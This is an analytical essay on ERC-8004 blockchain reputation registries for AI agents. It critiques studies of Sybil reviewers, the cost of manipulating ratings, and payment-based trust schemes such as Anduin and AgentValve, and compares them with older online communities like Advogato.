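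The objection is fair, since an operator with fake customers would give them permission. But the permission rule would also have stopped strangers from leaving bad ratings for agents they had never used, which the current rules do not prevent.

According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), each rating contains the agent's number, the reviewer's wallet, a numerical value, labels such as "quality" or "speed", and an optional link to supporting evidence. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but both the rating and the withdrawal remain public.

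ERC-8004 was designed to publish ratings in a common format and does not define an official score. Its designers expected other organisations to work out which reviewers to believe. The registry can calculate an average, but whoever requests it must choose which reviewers to include. Quicknode's service, for example, gives less weight to ratings from wallets with little history. Two services can therefore give the same agent different scores, so a registry has no single average reputation.

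### Registrations and working agents

The largest study of these registries is *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which Xiong, Li and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in October. It covers 173,473 agents on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
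| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |

The percentages in the second row amount to about 12,000 agents, or 7 per cent of the total. The study's summary describes their services as live, but the detailed analysis counts services declared in the files, whether or not they work. The number of working agents could therefore be lower.

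Many of the other entries are mass-produced. The description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation" appears in the files of 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents never had a link to a file. Owners who added a link after registering usually did so within a day, so an agent registered without one will probably never get one.

Registration numbers don't measure persistence, because an entry remains on the blockchain even if its owner abandons the agent. A better sign is whether the owner changed the entry or replied to a review more than a day after registering. Xiong and colleagues found such activity for about 1,600 agents. The share was 3.1 per cent on Base, 0.2 per cent on Ethereum and almost zero on BNB Smart Chain. These figures probably underestimate survival, since an agent can work for months without any change to its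 entry.

The earliest members of the Ethereum registry do not look like a promising core either. Kamvar and colleagues suggested choosing a trusted seed from a network's first members. The first 10,000 agents on Ethereum all registered within 7.7 hours. According to Liu, they belonged to only 394 wallets, and the ten largest owners held 51 per cent of the agents. One wallet held 779. Mafrur and Khusumanegara analysed the same agents in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) and found that only 67 declared a service.

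Ownership can look more concentrated than it is, because some platforms register agents on behalf of many users. On Base, for instance, a contract belonging to the platform Olas holds 605 identities for separate services. The first thousand agents on Ethereum would still have been a poor seed, because most of them were probably placeholders.

### What the ratings record

Feedback is grounded if it comes with evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach a record of a payment or task, but almost none do. Reviewers who attach no record may still have dealt with the agent, since the field is optional.

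Xiong and colleagues therefore looked elsewhere for signs of payment, checking whether reviewers on Base had ever made the type of transfer that agents commonly use for payments in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2 per cent had, and these reviewers wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings. The check can overcount customers because it includes payments to anyone. It also misses customers who used free services, paid in other currencies, or paid from one wallet and wrote reviews from another.

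Other evidence suggests that many ratings did not come from customers. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file at the end of the study, so a customer would have had to find out about them in some other way.

Some ratings are automatic status checks. Liu found that one automated reviewer wrote 645 of the 980 ratings for the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. Almost all of those 645 had labels for trust or liveness (whether an agent is online and responding). Such checks may be useful and accurate, but an agent that always responds can still give bad answers.

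The ratings also use different scales. On Base, reviewers entered 0 in all 2,946 ratings labeled "trade" and 1 in all 957 labeled "miner-vouch". Another 732 ratings record revenues, averaging about 1,640. An agent with one quality rating of 90 and one revenue entry of 1,640 would have an average of 865. Scales can differ even within one label. On Ethereum, some reviewers used "review" for a score out of 5 and others for a score out of 100, so a perfect 5 can look like a very low score out of 100.

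If scores measured a lasting quality of an agent, the same agent should get similar scores on different blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the correlation between their two scores was only 0.05. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to compare. For 28 agents with a wider range of scores on Ethereum and Base, the correlation was 0.14, also too weak to distinguish from chance.

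### Why an average is easy to move

Even if every rating used the same scale, an average based on a few of them would be fragile. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and the highest possible rating is v_max. After k more ratings at v_max, the mean is

(nm + k × v_max)/(n + k).

The smallest k that brings the mean up to a threshold τ is therefore

k = ⌈n(τ − m)/(v_max − τ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If four ratings average 80 and the maximum is 100, four top ratings bring the mean to 90, since 4 × 10/10 = 4. An agent with 100 ratings averaging 80 would need 100 more. A long record therefore gives some protection, but few agents have one. Rated agents have an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain.

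Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one more top rating to reach 90. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

Honest ratings have the same effect. One generous customer can lift an agent over the threshold, and a harsh one can shift its average even further. If an agent has four ratings averaging 80, a rating of 100 raises its mean to 84, while a rating of 0 lowers it to 64. A high average after two or three jobs is therefore weak evidence of reliability, even if nobody has tried to manipulate it.

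A median is harder to move than a mean, because extreme ratings count no more than moderate ones. But it offers little protection to an agent with a single rating, so the shortage of ratings is a more basic problem than the choice of average.

Ratings are also cheap. The median cost of submitting one was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. To estimate how much money depends on a good score, Xiong and colleagues added up the payments they could trace to individual agents on Base. Among agents with at least one such payment, the mean total was $16.74 and the median was $0.70, which is 259 times the median cost of a rating there.

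That ratio is a rough guide to the incentive to cheat, because it compares the cost of a rating with past income, not with the extra income that a better score would bring. The payment totals also leave out money received through shared wallets or through accounts that hold a payment until a job is finished. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that the registry sets no limit on how much a buyer could lose by relying on a score. Most agents had no traceable income, so operators may have had other reasons to collect ratings, such as making a new project look busy.

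The payments also give some idea of how much useful exchange takes place. Even among agents on Base with traceable income, half had received 70 cents or less. Sums this small may not yet give operators much reason to care about their agents' reputations.

Higher fees would make false ratings more expensive, but they would also discourage honest reviewers. A rating costs about twenty times as much on Ethereum as on Base, and Ethereum has about one-fortieth as many ratings.

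### Testing the Sybil estimates

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first coins. A new wallet usually needs someone to send it coins to pay transaction fees. If several reviewers' first coins traced back to the same wallet, the method flagged those reviewers as a possible coordinated group.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
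| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings if these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Average ratings per flagged reviewer | 2.8 | 630 | 41 |
| Average ratings per other reviewer | 11 | 35 | 32 |

The last two rows follow from the study's totals.

The method could flag unrelated people. Many people get their first coins from an exchange, a company that sells digital currency, and an exchange may send coins to thousands of customers from the same wallet. If 600 independent people wrote reviews and 240 of them got their first coins from one exchange wallet, the method would group those 240 together and flag 40 per cent of the reviewers, even though none of them controls more than one account.

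Xiong and colleagues excluded funding that came from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, but they do not mention excluding the ordinary wallets that exchanges can also use to pay customers. The flagged percentages are therefore not reliable counts of fake reviewers. A simple check would be to remove known exchange wallets and repeat the calculation.

The Ethereum figure is the most doubtful. Flagged reviewers there wrote fewer than three ratings each, compared with about eleven for the others. Accounts created for a quick campaign could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary customers who tried a few agents.

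Ratings with evidence of payment are similarly doubtful. On Base, 713 of the 770 ratings with a payment record came from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such records have no value as a sign of genuine feedback, since any reviewer can fill in the field. Yet 669 ratings on Base contained references that matched real transfers, and in 668 cases the money went to the shared payment account of one marketplace. The records do not link these payments to the rated agents. The reviewers may have been an operator's own accounts, or real customers whose wallets a single platform had set up.

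The evidence of coordination is much stronger on BNB Smart Chain, where one group of 20 reviewers with a common source of funds wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total there. Seventy-three per cent of these ratings had the same value, 70, and the group submitted 6,295 of them in its busiest 24 hours. Unrelated reviewers would be very unlikely to behave this way, even if their funds came from the same source.

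In an equally regular case on Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, and each wallet gave ten ratings of 100. Afterwards, 79 of them never made another transaction. The main method can flag independent reviewers, and it can also miss coordinated ones because it excludes smart-contract funding. Xiong and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show what share of all flagged reviewers were fake.

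Fake reviewers can lower scores as well as raise them. For agents on Ethereum that had ratings from both flagged and other reviewers, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised the median agent's score by 9 points, because the flagged reviewers had been harsher than the rest. The flagged ratings there seem more likely to come from an automated program that fills the registry with ratings than from an effort to promote particular agents.

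### Whether agents rate one another

If agents were building their own community, some of the ratings should come from other agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) looked for such ratings on Ethereum between 29 January and 9 June 2026. Agents rarely rated one another, and the network of ratings was sparse, with little clustering.

About 95 per cent of agents had no reviewer. Of the 1,652 with any reviewers, 1,473 had exactly one, and only 35 had more than four. These figures do not depend on any method for identifying Sybil accounts, so they are firmer evidence against a shared reputation than the flagged percentages. Multiple reviewers were even rarer among the first 10,000 agents, where Mafrur and Khusumanegara found more than one reviewer for only 18 of the 628 rated agents.

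Most ratings came from ordinary wallets, and OB-David raises the possibility that people still do most of the rating. But software can also use an ordinary wallet, as Liu's automated monitor did. The draft standard recommends, but does not require, that agents write reviews from a wallet listed in their own entry. An agent that uses another wallet will not look like an agent in the data, so ratings between agents may be more common than they appear.

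Readers who replied to the analysis suggested that agents might cooperate and judge one another without recording anything on a blockchain. OB-David agreed that this was a significant limitation, especially on Ethereum, where high fees discourage feedback. The data show that agents have not built a visible trust network in the Ethereum registry, but they may still have private records of whom to trust.

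OB-David also found that more active agents tended to have better reputations, but thinks this is probably because they had more opportunities to receive feedback. The Stack Exchange reputation score has a similar weakness.

### Heavy reviewers and a trusted core

A small number of reviewers write most of the ratings. According to Liu, three reviewers supplied 71.4 per cent of the ratings for the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, and a group of 20 supplied a similar share on BNB Smart Chain. These reviewers may look like the core of the registry.

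Heavy reviewers are not a core in the sense used for Stack Exchange, which requires dense links among the members. Only registered agents can receive ratings, and most reviewers are ordinary wallets, so two heavy reviewers usually cannot rate each other. There may therefore be no links among them. The network then looks like separate hubs, each surrounded by agents that have no other reviewer.

A researcher could get around this by linking any two reviewers who rated the same agent, but coordinated accounts would then look like an ideal core. The group of 20 rated 312 agents, and the figures in Xiong and colleagues' study imply that each member rated about 139 of them. If members had chosen agents at random, any two would have about 62 in common, so every pair would almost certainly be linked, as the operator's 20 copies were in the ten-member community.

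A reviewer who submits many ratings is not necessarily reliable. Testing reliability requires comparing the ratings with how well the agents actually worked, which none of these studies did. This comparison would be easiest for liveness ratings, because a researcher could contact the same agents and see whether they respond. The studies also did not measure how many heavy reviewers stayed active from one month to the next, so the stability of this group is unknown.

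No study appears to have tested whether agents with good early ratings last longer. Mafrur and Khusumanegara found that agents with a registration link, or with registrations on several blockchains, were more likely to have feedback. They did not track which agents survived.

Related research outside the registries does not establish whether early trust predicts survival. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market, agents with better records of paying for work ended up wealthier, but the outcome was wealth, not survival. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured how long 15,082 Moltbook accounts stayed active. The average was 85 hours for the earliest accounts and less than one hour for the latest, partly because the later accounts had less time before the data ended. The survival figures also do not take ratings into account.

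The registries already contain enough agents for a first test of whether early ratings predict the survival of individual agents. If we remove all ratings from flagged reviewers, about 1,230 agents with a declared service still have at least one rating. A researcher could use the blockchain to date those ratings, keep only the ones from each agent's first month, and check every few weeks whether the service still works. The checks would have to be new, because Xiong and colleagues looked at the registration files only once, at the end of their study. To study communities, the researcher would also need to know which agents regularly deal with one another, and the registries record very little about that.

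## Tests of ratings that start from a trusted set

*Anduin*, from the research arm of the company Circle, scores providers by their customers' payments and ignores written ratings. Posting a rating on a public registry costs almost nothing, but an operator who pays someone else's agent gives up the money. The data come from x402, a payment system in which an agent requests a service from a server, receives a price, and sends a signed payment. Each buyer's trusted set consists of the providers it has already paid, whereas EigenTrust uses one trusted seed for everybody. Circle has a commercial interest in such a system because it issues USDC, the currency of most x402 payments.

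### Maximum flow in a small payment network

Each payment record is like a pipe whose capacity is the total amount paid. The maximum flow between two points is the most that could pass from one to the other without exceeding the capacity of any pipe. Circle's researchers consider only three-step routes, which go from the buyer to a provider it has paid, then to another customer of that provider, and then to a new provider that this customer has paid.

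Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $4 and now needs a translator. Two other customers of the weather service have used a translator called T. One paid $8 to each service, and the other paid $1 to each. The paths from the weather service through these two customers to T could carry $9, but only $4 can leave the buyer, so the maximum flow to T is $4.

An attacker now sets up a rival translator, X, opens a thousand accounts and has each pay X $1,000. The attacker gets the money back and loses only the transaction fees. The flow from the buyer to X is still zero, because none of the accounts has paid the weather service. If one of them pays the weather service $1, the flow to X becomes 1. Each further dollar paid this way adds 1 to the flow, up to a limit of 4, because the attacker cannot change what the buyer has already paid.

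This ceiling also makes good providers hard to tell apart, since every translator that reaches 4 gets the same score. In Circle's tests, the method produced ties for 78 per cent of buyers. The researchers therefore tried two looser versions. The first gives each of the other customers a separate copy of the buyer's $4 pipe, so T scores 4 + 1 = 5. The second pools the copies, so $8 can leave the buyer and T scores 8.

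In the pooled version, the buyer's past spending no longer limits the score, and extra accounts do help an attacker. If one account pays the weather service $9, X scores only 4. If three accounts pay it $3 each, and also pay X, X scores 9 and overtakes T. The attacker pays the weather service $9 in both cases. *Anduin* proves that in all three versions, a fake provider's score cannot exceed what the attacker pays to the buyer's known providers.

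### Results for 813 buyers

The full dataset has 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made on 16 blockchains over 157 days to 26 August 2026. The median payment was one cent. Circle's researchers computed ratings from the 90 days before 21 June, then checked the first new provider that each buyer paid in the following 30 days. A good rating should have put that provider at the top of the buyer's list, which averaged 381 candidates.

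To calculate the cost of manipulation, they added a fake provider to the records and worked out the cheapest payments that would put it first on every buyer's list. The table gives this cost in dollars and as a share of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in total.

| Method | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | 3.7% | $217,539 (526%) | $310 |
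| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 (0.9%) | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 (11%) | $898 |
| Separate copies | 20.0% | $4,330 (10%) | $494 |
| Pooled copies | 22.8% | $8,259 (20%) | $554 |

Collaborative filtering looks at the other customers of providers the buyer already knows and counts how many have also paid the candidate. It is easy to manipulate because a payment of any size makes an account a customer.

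The pooled version did slightly better, at 23.6 per cent, when the researchers used the logarithm of the amounts paid, but they calculated the 20 per cent cost of manipulation with ordinary dollars and fees. Even then, it beat collaborative filtering by only about three buyers in 813. Its main advantage is therefore its resistance to manipulation, since first place costs 23 times as much.

First place costs the most under the usage count, where an attacker would need 12.8 million payments to overtake the busiest provider. The paper defines usage as the number of distinct buyers, but there were only 136,646 buyers, so the test must have counted payments. A place in the top 25 costs much less under every method, and it may be enough for an attacker if buyers look beyond the first result.

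An attacker can also target one rich buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and in the pooled version, first place on its list cost $291, or 2.3 per cent of that spending. The true cost could be lower, because the researchers count payments to honest providers as a complete loss, even though the attacker receives a service in return. An operator that already buys a lot from popular providers could use those purchases to promote its own provider for little more than the fees.

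### When a payment is not a sign of trust

*Anduin* assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. If the attacker owned the weather service in the example, its accounts could pay both the weather service and X, and the attacker would get back everything except the fees. X could then reach the ceiling of 4 under ordinary maximum flow. The pooled version has no such ceiling, so if a hundred accounts each paid $4 to both services, X would score 400. One honest sale to a buyer could therefore let an operator cheaply promote all its other services to that buyer.

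The assumption is strong, because a provider becomes known after a single payment. In Circle's data, 51 per cent of buyer-provider pairs had dealt with each other only once. The method has no negative ratings, so a buyer who paid for a useless answer and never returned would still have that provider in its trusted set until the payment was more than 90 days old.

Repeat payments seem more convincing, and counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider raised accuracy to 25.5 per cent. But repeat payments can also be misleading. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 137 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days to June 2026. In 21 per cent of these payments, wallets paid themselves or passed money around a closed group. Another 64 per cent stayed within a group of wallets linked mainly by a common source of funds. Some of these groups may be platforms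 that hold money for real customers, but their payments don't show that independent parties chose to deal with each other.

The wallets behind the fictitious payments also stayed active the longest. Of those active for more than a week, 94 per cent were still active after four weeks, compared with 59 per cent of the customers of advertised services that Ling and colleagues could not link to an operator. The median wallet stayed active for 220 days in the first group and 16 days in the second. A researcher looking for a stable core of returning customers would therefore mainly find wallets that circulate an operator's own money.

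This may also affect Circle's accuracy figures. The researchers removed payments from a wallet to itself and considered only providers with at least two buyers, but an operator with several wallets can easily meet that minimum. If an operator moves its wallets one after another from one of its services to the next, the first wallets to move will predict where the others go. Any method based on shared customers will then look accurate, even though no buyer has judged quality. Repeating the test without linked wallets would show how much they affect the figures.

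The results also come from an unusual group, the 813 buyers who make up 0.6 per cent of the 136,646 in the 90-day period. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 paid anyone in the next 30 days, and 813 of those tried a new provider that already had at least two buyers.

A new buyer has no known providers, so the method cannot rate anyone for it. *Anduin* suggests starting with a curated list of approved providers, citing products from Circle and from Coinbase, another digital-currency company, as examples, but somebody still has to choose that trusted seed. A new provider also has no rating until another customer of one of the buyer's known providers pays it. The payment records can therefore give very little guidance in the first weeks of a market.

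### Limiting losses instead of ranking providers

*AgentValve* limits how much money honest buyers can have at risk. Each agent extends trust to others, measured in money, and a smart contract approves a payment only if the unused trust along routes from buyer to seller covers it. If honest agents have two links worth $10 each to a group of accounts run by one attacker, they can have at most $20 at risk in the group at any time, however many accounts it contains.

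Trust starts from a few agents that the designers assume are honest. A new provider can buy its first trust with an equal, non-refundable fee, such as $50 for $50 of trust. After each payment, the buyer can give a verdict. A good verdict adds direct trust equal to the payment, a neutral one leaves trust unchanged, and a bad one destroys the trust that supported the payment at every step of the route.

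The limit held in simulations with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, as the proof requires. But it applies only to the money at risk at any one moment, so losses can add up over time. A buyer that doesn't notice bad work may give a good verdict, which lets the seller take more next time. If the buyer gives no verdict before the deadline, the contract restores the trust and the seller can cheat again. The protection is therefore weakest for work that is hard to check.

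It can also block honest payments. The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. Only 13 went through when each payment could use a single route of at most two steps. With up to eight routes of at most ten steps, 50 went through. Of the 50 that failed, 44 would have failed under any limits because there was too little trust between buyer and seller. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with many more links, nearly all payments succeeded under the looser limits. A young market would probably look more like the Ethereum network.

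Longer routes also let hostile buyers do more damage, because a false complaint destroys trust at every step. For each dollar these buyers pay to honest sellers, the guarantee caps the trust they can destroy between honest agents at $1 if routes are limited to two steps, and at $9 if the limit is ten.

Approving a simple payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum, which is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. At that price, the system would be worth using only for larger jobs.

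### Binding agents to operators and requiring a stake

Neither system reveals who runs an agent. A credential that binds each agent to its operator would, but somebody has to issue it, as with the certified names that Friedman and Resnick proposed. It also would not show whether the agent does good work. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure and point out that open environments have no central authority.

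A stake is a deposit that an operator loses if its agent cheats. It deters cheating only if the expected loss is greater than the gain. If an agent can gain $10 by cheating and customers detect a third of such cases, the deposit has to be more than $30. An operator with a hundred agents would need a hundred deposits, which makes copying expensive, though a large company might not mind. Somebody also has to decide when an agent has cheated, and *Anduin* notes that systems with paid evaluators can have minimum charges of around $1, a hundred times the typical x402 payment.

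| Remedy | Openness | Privacy | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anduin* | Anyone can take part without permission | Relies on public payment records | New buyers get no ratings, and new providers need a first customer |
| *AgentValve* | Designers choose the first trusted agents, and too little trust blocks honest payments | Makes payments and verdicts public | New providers pay a non-refundable fee for their first trust |
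| Operator binding | An issuer decides whose credentials to accept | At least the issuer learns who runs each agent | Operators need acceptable proof of identity |
| Stake | Anyone with enough money can join, but somebody must settle disputes | Operators can remain anonymous | Operators must lock up money for each agent |

Of the four, only operator binding would directly show whether the members of a core are independent. It also takes away the most privacy.

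### Resistance to manipulation and survival

The tests of Anduin and AgentValve measured how well the systems resist manipulation, not whether a market that uses them lasts longer. x402 shows how different the two outcomes can be. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the number of wallets paying on Base fell from 175,234 to 14,581, while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832, so total payments roughly tripled. Ling and colleagues also found that the largest sustained fall in payments began on 1 January, the day the main company processing them started charging a fee, so much of the activity had apparently depended on free processing.

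Manipulation can bring a community down. Discourse's *The Digg Lesson* (2026) attributes the collapse of Digg to it. Digg was a relaunched discussion site where members could no longer tell whether votes came from people. Discourse makes software for running online communities and has an interest in this explanation, but Digg's own statement that "trust is the product" supports it.

Advogato, a site for free-software developers, had a trusted seed from the start and still lost members. Its founder, Raph Levien, had devised a trust measure meant to withstand attack, but reviewers kept rejecting his papers on it for lack of evidence, according to Salon (2000). He launched the site in November 1999, partly to test the theory.

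Members certified one another, and the software calculated the maximum flow of trust from a seed that Levien had written into it. Accounts closer to the seed had a larger capacity. Each account used one unit of its capacity for its own acceptance and could pass the rest to accounts it had certified. If an attacker fooled a member with a capacity of 10, at most nine of the attacker's accounts could be accepted. Only accepted accounts could post articles and comments.

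The method seems to have worked at first. Levien (2004) reported in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* that after about 18 months the site had over 1,000 active accounts and very little spam or trolling, and called this strong anecdotal evidence. Levien still concluded in a 2009 book chapter, *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, that the site's trust measures had fulfilled their goals.

However, Jesse Ruderman showed in *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* that the theory had a flaw. An attacker could fool one member near the seed and many distant ones, then use the first to raise the capacity of the others. The number of accounts this brought in could grow with the square of the attacker's effort.

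There is no sign that such an attack caused the site's decline. Willison (2006) noted in September 2006 that Advogato was going offline. In erdi.dev's *RSS feeds to ease transition from Advogato* (2006), a former member described people moving to their own blogs and having less time for the projects that had brought them to Advogato. Another site, Planet Advogato, collected posts from former members' blogs, so some of the exchange continued elsewhere. The former member's account is only one person's and includes no figures for the site's activity, but the explanation resembles what happened at Friendster and Stack Overflow, whose users also found alternatives.

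Advogato survived that announcement because Steven Rainwater, a volunteer, helped keep it running. It closed in 2016, about 17 years after its launch, which is a long life for an online community. The trust measure may have helped by keeping out spam in the early years, but it could not give members a reason to keep writing there once they had their own blogs.
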